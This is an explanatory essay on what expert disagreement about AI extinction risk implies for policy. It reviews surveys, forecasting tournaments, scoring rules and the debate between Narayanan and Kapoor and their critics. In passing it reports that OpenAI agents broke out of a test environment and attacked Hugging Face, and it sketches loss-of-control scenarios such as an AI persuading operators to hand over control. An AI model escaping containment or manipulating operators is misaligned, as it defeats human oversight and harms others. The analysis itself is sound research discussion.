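# Whether expert disagreement about AI catastrophe means the risk is low, high or merely uncertain

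## How divided the experts are, and the two conclusions drawn from it

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could destroy humanity or permanently leave humanity without control of its future. In surveys, some put the probability at zero and others put it close to 100%. *AI catastrophe* means human extinction, or harm of comparable scale, caused by AI. A person's *credence* in a claim is how strongly they believe it, expressed as a probability. Someone with a 10% credence in rain tomorrow would consider nine-to-one odds against rain fair.

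People disagree about what the spread of these probability estimates means for policy. Some conclude that the danger is speculative and that governments may set it aside. Others think even the estimates at the low end are too high to ignore. A third group concludes only that nobody knows how large the risk is. Which group is right depends partly on what the experts said and what question they were answering.

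The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, left Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose neural network research helped found the field, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic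 and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

Higher estimates came from video interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, held with twelve current and former employees of the big AI laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade cautioned that it approached people through its own contacts and that mostly those with something to say agreed to talk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the interviews.

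The optimists in the L.A. Times' account gave reasons but no percentages. They expect people to test and monitor AI closely enough to prevent catastrophes, and cite nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K bug as feared disasters that people averted by adjusting. They also argue that even a very powerful AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. The numbers in that month's headlines therefore came largely from one side, which is a reason to look at surveys rather than at whoever happened to speak up.

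Such a month gives a reader two sorts of evidence. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The attack is *first-order evidence*, which is evidence about the matter itself, in this case how AI systems behave and might behave. Hubinger thinks extinction is a serious possibility, while other informed people look at much the same systems and do not think so. Their disagreement is *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well people have judged the first-order evidence. Readers who cannot assess the July attack for themselves have mostly higher-order evidence to go on.

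### Two inferences from the same disagreement

Both popular conclusions rest on higher-order evidence, and in conversation both usually leave out steps. The *discounting inference* goes from "experts are divided" to "the risk is speculative and governments may give it little or no weight". With the missing steps supplied, it runs:

1. Experts' credences in AI catastrophe range from about zero to near certainty.
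2. When experts are that divided, the first-order evidence does not establish the risk.
3. A risk that the evidence does not establish is speculative.
4. Governments may give a speculative risk little or no weight.
5. Therefore governments may give AI catastrophe little or no weight.

The inference works only if "establish" has one meaning that makes both the second and fourth premises true. If it means something close to proof, the second premise is easy to grant, but the fourth is hard to accept, because governments insure and regulate against many things nobody has proved will happen. If it means only "give some reason to worry", the fourth premise looks fair, but the second no longer follows from the fact of disagreement, because experts can be divided over a danger that still gives all of them some reason to worry.

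The *minimum-estimate inference* goes from "even the more optimistic credible experts give a non-negligible probability" to "governments must take the risk seriously":

1. Even the more optimistic credible experts give AI catastrophe a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is not negligible.
2. The probability on which governments should act is no lower than the lowest credible estimate.
3. A probability of *p* or more of harm on that scale is enough to require serious precautions.
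4. Therefore governments must take AI catastrophe seriously.

The argument depends on who counts as credible. If the lowest credible estimate is 1%, *p* is one in 100. If a forecaster who says 0.12% is credible, *p* falls to about one in 830. If someone who answers zero is credible, the first premise is false. Anyone making the argument must therefore say whom to exclude, and give a better reason than that the person's estimate is low.

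The two arguments start from claims about surveys, and these claims do not contradict each other. Expert estimates of the risk can range from zero to near certainty while most optimists still put it at about 1%. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about which of these facts matters.

### What the surveys have measured

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, questioning researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. There were 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to the counts that accompany its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its general question on catastrophe asks for the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

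In the October 2023 survey round, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the distribution of all 1,321 answers to the general question. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

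AI Impacts ran its next survey round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, the month of Coxon's resignation. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six venues, including the NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Of the 1,489 answers that AI Impacts pooled from three versions of the question, 51% were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reported that about a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and about a quarter were 25% or higher, and concluded that the field "can't agree on anything".

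In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject specialists and *superforecasters* (generalists with a strong measured record on short-term questions) how likely various threats were to wipe out humanity by 2100. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Among all the specialists and superforecasters, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers ran from roughly one in a million to 37%. The figures are dated, since participants gave them before the release of ChatGPT, but people still quote them, partly because few later studies have asked specialists and practised forecasters the same question.

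The Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial study, in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. Because the Institute chose the participants for their disagreement, the gap shows how far apart two camps can be, but it doesn't show how many people belong to each.

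In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only meeting polled leaders in AI safety and in work on other threats to human survival, and 59 of them agreed to have their answers made public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and nobody gave less than 5%. People who chose this work because they think the danger is serious would be expected to give high numbers. The question also didn't specify a cause, so the answers can include engineered pandemics and nuclear war. At least one respondent was thinking of nuclear war, though as a possible result of technological advances.

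Finally, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 international experts in late 2025 with the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. If organisations and governments carried on as before, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The highest likelihood among the top-ranked risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. But harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, damage on a civilisational scale to things such as democratic norms, or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, an amount that a single severe hurricane can cost.

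| Survey and date | Who answered | Outcome asked about | Horizon | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% | Middle 90%, experts and superforecasters together, zeros left out: about 0.0001% to 37% |
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% | As in the row above |
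| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,321 published AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70%; mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute adversarial study, published 2024 | 22 people chosen for opposed views | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% | The gap between the two groups |
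| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Published AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | 10% | Middle half: 1% to 25%; mean 18.3% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 international AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm, for each of 24 risks | Late 2030 | Panel mean, not median: 21.5% for dangerous capabilities | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
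| Poll of AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people at an invitation-only meeting | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment, no cause named | 2100 | 25% | Middle half: 14% to 50%; all answers: 5% to 95% |

The disagreement is therefore real, and it is large within groups as well as between them. Among AI Impacts' respondents, who were all selected the same way, the most worried quarter put the risk at least 25 times as high as the least worried quarter.

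The government-backed *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) synthesizes research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings. Its secretariat draws staff from the UK AI Security Institute and from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. The report is not a poll of experts, and it carries a disclaimer that it need not represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or the governments involved. The January 2025 edition describes how experts disagree about loss of control, meaning AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts think this implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. That split fits the quartiles of the December 2024 survey fairly well.

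### What the numbers cannot show

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. About 760 of the 1,489 people in the pooled analysis, or 51%, gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The share among all of the nearly 20,000 invited would be about 4% if every nonrespondent had given a lower chance, and about 96% if every one had given 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but applying the 51% to the whole group assumes that the people who replied resemble those who did not.

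AI Impacts has tried to check that assumption. The peer-reviewed version of the 2023 study, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, evaluates participation bias across groups of researchers. Such checks can compare only observable traits, such as country or seniority, and not how worried people were before they opened the e-mail. The bias could push the results either way, because worried researchers may be keener to answer, or those who find the topic silly may be keener to record an estimate of zero.

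AI Impacts thinks its 2024 survey probably included too few employees of the leading AI companies, since these companies publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its names. This could lower or raise the survey's risk estimates, depending on whether working at such a company makes people better informed or merely more alarmed.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers common criticisms of the method, reports that four wordings of the extinction question produced similar medians, 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. This is a good reply to the charge that the result is an artefact of one loaded phrase. However, the fourth wording was about a narrower event, extinction or disempowerment caused by human *inability to control* future AI systems. Every case of that is also a case of AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment, so no one can consistently give it a higher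 probability. Different researchers answered each version, and naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture. The difference of five percentage points is as large as the whole rise in the median between 2023 and 2024.

In the same survey, answers about timing depend even more on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The 2024 forecasts gave an even chance by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts does not fully understand the 56-year difference and attributes part of it to definitions and framing. Researchers whose forecasts move by half a century with the phrasing probably do not have a settled estimate of the probability of extinction. Some of the variation between experts may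 be variation that a single expert would show if asked in several ways on several days.

Reporters then leave out part of the question. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the 2023 survey were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, which a respondent may think much more likely than extinction. One safety leader polled in February 2026 put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said need not make for a bad future.

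Between 2023 and 2024 the median answer to the general question doubled, while the mean rose by about two points. People answering such questions favor round figures such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median tends to stay still and then jump. In the pooled 2024 answers, 51% of researchers were at 10% or above; had that share been two points lower, the median would have fallen below 10%. A modest shift of opinion that moved the middle researcher from one round figure to the next would produce the same results, so saying that researchers became twice as worried in a year overstates the change.

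Hubinger's "more than 10%" and the 2024 survey's median of 10% are estimates of different things. His is for extinction alone within ten years, while the survey's is for extinction or disempowerment at any time. A risk of 10% per decade that continued unchanged until 2100 would add up to about 54%. Hubinger may not expect the risk to continue at that rate, since the danger could be concentrated in the years when people first build very capable systems. But his estimate for extinction this century must still exceed 10%, and his estimate for extinction or disempowerment at any time must be at least as high as that.

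The Delphi study causes the most confusion. After quoting Hinton on extinction, NDTV introduced the study's 10% by remarking that not all estimates are so alarming, as if it were a milder answer to the same question. The two answers aren't comparable, and a sceptic about extinction could consistently accept every figure in the study. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of what the panel believes, given their definitions of harm, and warn that the thresholds for different sorts of harm may not be equally severe. The 24 risks also overlap, so the percentages can't simply be added together. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

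*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), reports that experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would be a grave harm, but the forecast is conditional and concerns a political outcome, so it should not be grouped with estimates of extinction risk. An earlier LEAP result shows how easily reporting can change a forecast's meaning. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute first reported one figure as a plain probability, although it had asked panellists to predict what share of their fellow panellists would later say that a scenario of rapid progress had come closest to the truth. After criticism, the Institute rewrote the sentence to say that the average expert expects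 23% of the panel to say so. Someone could expect that and still think rapid progress very unlikely, or quite likely.

Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Critics of the extinction surveys can fairly cite it as a sign that the topic is not a priority for most researchers. As Portfolio remarks, it does not refute the probabilities in those surveys, because a person can give a distant disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about the fraud and misinformation happening now. AI Impacts' respondents answered in that way. For the next thirty years, 83% of them saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

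The same researchers also disagree about what to do. When asked which worldwide pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than today's, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one.

Published polls influence what people say next, so answers to later polls may not be independent judgements. Kauk put the general question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 large language models, the type of AI system behind today's chatbots. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect the training data and the developers' choices, and that AI systems may therefore give an impression of agreement about the risk where people disagree. Human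 experts read the same polls, and nobody has measured how many of those who answered 10% in the 2024 data reached that figure themselves and how many repeated a number already in circulation.

Researchers gave the December 2024 answers some 21 months before AI Impacts published them, and a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. More recently, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian report on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all. Cybernews did not ask for probabilities, so "very plausible" may mean 5% to one researcher and 60% to another.

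## The case that expert disagreement is a reason to discount the risk

Disagreement alone is a weak reason to discount the risk, but a stronger argument starts from why experts disagree. When experts weigh the same solid evidence differently, their estimates still reflect some of that evidence. But if the estimates run from zero to near certainty because hardly any evidence constrains them, a government learns little from the lowest, the highest or the average.

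The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument at length in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They ask how seriously governments should take the threat when researchers lack a consensus, and answer that forecasts of human extinction from AI are "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". In a preface to their 2026 repost of the essay, they say today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. Nor do they object to numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

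### No past cases and no theory

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by reasoning from past cases or from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no other way, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

Reasoning from past cases is *inductive* and needs a *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question that their frequency is a guide. A car insurer uses accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different set of drivers might shift the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, observed that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, yet a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international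 agreement or a forced currency conversion.

People have proposed estimating the risk from AI by comparison with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) will be built or whether people would lose control of it, and the size of the risk depends mostly on those two questions. They concede that no event has a single correct reference class (the set of similar past events used to estimate its probability), and that AI differs from other cases only in degree. But they argue that the resemblance here is too weak to support a numerical estimate.

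*Deductive* estimates come from a theory of how the event would happen. The estimate for asteroid impacts is a good example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and they use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to big ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, then indicate how large an impact must be to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together these give a defensible probability for a catastrophe that has never happened in human history.

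Nobody has an equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and governance. Some researchers have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming it would take about as much as the human brain uses, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were right, the estimates would only help predict when such AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

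That leaves *subjective* probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the top quarter's estimates started at only 1%, and the bottom quarter's were too close to zero to read on the published chart. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

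Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' written reasons. Some forecasters imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined an AI accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. One reassuring idea was that AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they think anyone could do it equally well. Hinton, whose 10% estimate made headlines, said in the same BBC interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, pointed this out in the Financial Times in September 2026.

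A better model would not remove the guesswork either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that an honest estimate of an unlikely disaster must allow for the chance that the analysis behind it is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and add that no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong. Forecasters who follow Bostrom's advice therefore have to guess that probability, which makes their final estimate a guess too.

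### The alien landing

The two authors write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, readers would ask for the evidence before giving the number any weight. Most percentages people see, such as the chance of rain, come from tested methods, and people give the same trust to percentages that don't. Amanda Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) builds on the essay and calls an individual's probability of AI doom "a hunch with a percent sign".

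Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record in forecasting elections, wars or economic data doesn't show that a person can judge the chance of extinction from AI. They give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is no sign of skill at predicting alien landings.

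Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told reporters that scientific claims must be ones that people can "prove or disprove", according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Waiting a decade would do little to test forecasts of extinction, because someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction in that time still puts the odds of survival at nine to one. If humanity survives, both the 10% forecaster and the 0.1% forecaster can say that the likelier outcome happened.

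The alien comparison is a good objection to a bare number, which is all most newspaper readers got from Hubinger, but it is weaker against the case behind the number. No one has seen alien spacecraft on their way here, whereas several companies are openly trying to build AI that improves itself, and OpenAI's agents have already attacked Hugging Face. A person can find those facts worrying without knowing how to turn them into a percentage. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for this when they write that past disasters and inventions can give qualitative insight.

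### Two forecasters whom a scoreboard cannot separate

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if forecasting skill did carry over from other subjects, a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers without it showing in their track record, because of how forecasts are scored.

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score*, written as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. The table gives the penalties for two forecasts of a rare event.

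| Forecast | Brier penalty if nothing happens | Brier penalty if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if nothing happens | Logarithmic penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

Suppose the true chance of an event is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%. The forecast is too high by a factor of 10,000, but the event will almost certainly not happen, and the penalty will then be only 0.0001 under the Brier score or about 0.01 under the logarithmic score. Either is negligible next to the penalties for ordinary questions. A forecaster who says zero, however, gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if the event happens.

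Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. In each set, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%, so F is the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many forecasts it would take to show this with 95% confidence.

Forecasters F and G differ only on the one event in a hundred whose true probability is below 1%, which G overestimates. On those events, G's expected penalty is higher by roughly 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.0001 under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the gap is a hundred times smaller, about 0.0001 and 0.000001. Scores also vary by chance from one event to the next, with a variance of around 0.1, so chance moves the average score over N events by about √(0.1/N). Reducing that to a third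 of the gap between F and G takes about a hundred million events under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

That conclusion is too strong. F and G answer different questions in the example, so the luck in one forecaster's score doesn't cancel the luck in the other's. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 out of 100 of them, and most of the luck would cancel. About a hundred thousand questions would then be enough under either score. Roughly a thousand of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. G's forecasts imply that ten of the thousand will happen, and on average five will. Answering a hundred thousand questions would still take 27 years at ten a day, so no human forecaster will have such a record.

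Rare events are also only a small part of the test in the example, but a tester could ask about nothing else. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million. After 300 independent questions, almost certainly none of the events will have happened. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%. A few hundred well-chosen questions can therefore reveal the most extreme overestimates.

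Catching it would still tell us little about AI, since the 300 questions would have to concern floods, bank failures or other things that happen often enough to count. A forecaster who avoids overestimating the risk of floods may still have poor judgement about superintelligence, which is the same problem as in the example of the election forecaster and the aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends far more on that problem than on the arithmetic of scores.

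The Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid waiting for questions to resolve by using *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that result but doubt that it extends to AI. The method depends on forecasters having no better way to predict what others will say than to work hard on the question itself. Once the tournament's medians were public, participants in any later round could start from those.

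Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of the risk are too high, partly because worried people may be more likely to take up AI research or forecasting, and partly because of how forecasts are scored. Suppose a forecaster believes the true chance lies between 0.01% and 10%, with every tenfold step equally likely. The median of that belief is about 0.3%, but the mean is about 1.4%, and reporting the mean gives the best expected score. Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. But the mean is the right number for someone who has to act, because it is the chance of the event given everything that person believes. The gap between the two numbers is therefore a weak argument that forecasters inflate the risk.

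### Three conclusions that people run together

People who hear this argument may conclude that the risk is low, that experts' estimates of it are uninformative, or that governments should not use those estimates to guide policy. These are separate claims. Uninformative estimates cannot show that the risk is low, and estimates that carry some information might still be a poor basis for law. A company may reasonably act on the hunch of an adviser it trusts, but a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine.

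Narayanan and Kapoor claim that estimates of the risk are uninformative and should not guide policy. They argue separately that people can keep control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reason from the slow spread of earlier technologies, present their forecast as the median outcome, and don't attempt any probabilities. They depart from their own position on estimates once, in the 2024 essay. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist with a 15% estimate, and they replied that this was about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimist. Their reply implies that a techno-optimist's estimate would be around 0.015%, but they have no more method for that figure than Khan had for hers.

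Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting under their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, since those people use high estimates to justify them. That may be a fair way to decide who has to argue first, but the claim that restrictions would make things worse still needs its own evidence.

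Another reader gave a reason to distrust the estimates, one that Narayanan and Kapoor had left out. Policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk, but a single probability of catastrophe already includes a guess about which measures people will take. For asteroids, we can calculate the risk if nobody acts. For AI there is no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. If an expert estimates a 1% risk because she expects strict regulation, her estimate doesn't justify dropping the regulation, because it would be higher without it.

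Some commentators reject numerical estimates of the risk but do not dismiss the danger. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but says it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* takes much the same position.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes policymakers as inclined to dismiss concerns about existential risk from AI as "overblown and speculative". But prominent people who call the risk low seldom give expert disagreement as their reason. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried instead about losing to China, according to Constantin's (2026) *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants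 global rules*. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, thinks that companies can manage the risks, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*.

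GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* answers "Not really" to the question of whether AI could kill everyone, partly because no one entirely agrees on what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outdoes most people at most tasks. When pressed for details, Coxon could offer only examples such as a synthetic virus or an attack on infrastructure. The column also mentions the companies' financial interest in hype and a long history of panics over new technology. At its strongest, the argument is that people who cannot agree on what the dangerous thing is, or describe how it would kill everyone, have not yet stated a hypothesis that deserves a high probability. This is a reasonable objection to an estimate of 50% but a much weaker one to an estimate of 1%, and an AI system can do damage whether or not anyone agrees to call it AGI. The columnist still wants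 regulation because of nearer dangers such as large-scale hacking.

Prakash Narayanan, a technology podcaster and former investment banker (not Arvind Narayanan), argues most directly from opinion to low risk. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, he told Shapira that the chance of doom by that date is "literally zero". He said that at least four billion people don't believe in doom by 2050 and that all economists agree with him. His main argument concerns AI itself: somebody has to pay for every data centre, and in a market with many competitors no single AI can take control of the future. Competition might well make a takeover by one system less likely. The headcount adds little, since most of the four billion have never studied the question. Not all economists agree with him either, as Noah Smith gave 0.1% in another of Shapira's debates. And a competitive market doesn't justify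 a probability of zero, because zero would commit Prakash Narayanan to keeping his view whatever happened next.

### Why forecast something that has never happened

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and before that at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied soon after the 2024 essay appeared. She thinks probabilities are useful even for events without precedent, partly because words are vaguer. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write of policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", which readers will take to mean very different probabilities.

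Numerical estimates also let people see how they would respond to new events. Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then cuts off the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance, and raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance, and raises theirs only to 10.2%. They now know that they disagreed partly about cyberattacks, which they can investigate.

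Her figures for the first person are inconsistent. If that person gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand if it happened, their current estimate of catastrophe must be at least one in 100,000, ten times the one in a million she gives. An estimate of one in a million could rise to at most one in 10,000 after the attack. But the error helps her argument, since nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat more likely" instead of numbers.

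Hickman accepts that the most important risks often lack a clear reference class, and gives nuclear escalation as an example. The analyst James Acton has compared forecasting it to predicting a modern US presidential election using only results from before the electoral system changed in 1804. He recommends trying anyway, because it makes people ask useful questions, such as how a Ukrainian move to retake Crimea would change the odds of nuclear use.

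She also values seeing a forecast change over time. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% within days, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion came on 24 February. Over the same weeks, commentators were flatly predicting that it would not happen. The example is good evidence that forecasting can work, but it doesn't support forecasts of extinction, because invasions have plenty of precedents, the troop build-up was visible by satellite, and the answer came within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for such events.

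Hickman's better point is that some people are repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves and others are not, and that the second group probably understands something the first has missed. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at forecasting AI milestones is measurable and worth having, but they object to the milestones people choose. When they wrote, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that figure only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think is a poor guide to the wider world.

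The remaining disagreement is about how well forecasting skill in one area transfers to another. A good record of forecasting AI progress is some evidence that a person can predict when very capable systems will arrive, but much weaker evidence that they can predict whether people could control them. Sceptics and worried experts could share the same forecast of capabilities and still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred.

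### Smaller disasters that people can count

In his Financial Times column, Harford discussed an attempt to narrow that gap, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO). Tetlock is part of the project, in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters of different sizes. These range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to see whether the smaller disasters happen, which may provide evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, at 8.5% by 2050.

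Like the asteroid method, AIRO uses many small events to estimate the risk of a rare large one. But asteroid researchers also know how the frequency of impacts varies with their size, a relation that holds because small and large impacts have the same physical cause. AI disasters may not be like that. A thousand deaths from a faulty medical system and the loss of control over a superintelligent one could have so little in common that we could learn nothing about the second by counting the first. Counts would be more useful for disasters that share a cause with the feared one, such as agents that break out of their test environments and do damage. A steady rise in those would be a reason for sceptics to worry. If they stayed rare while AI agents became far more capable and more common, people who fear a catastrophe would have reason to worry somewhat less.

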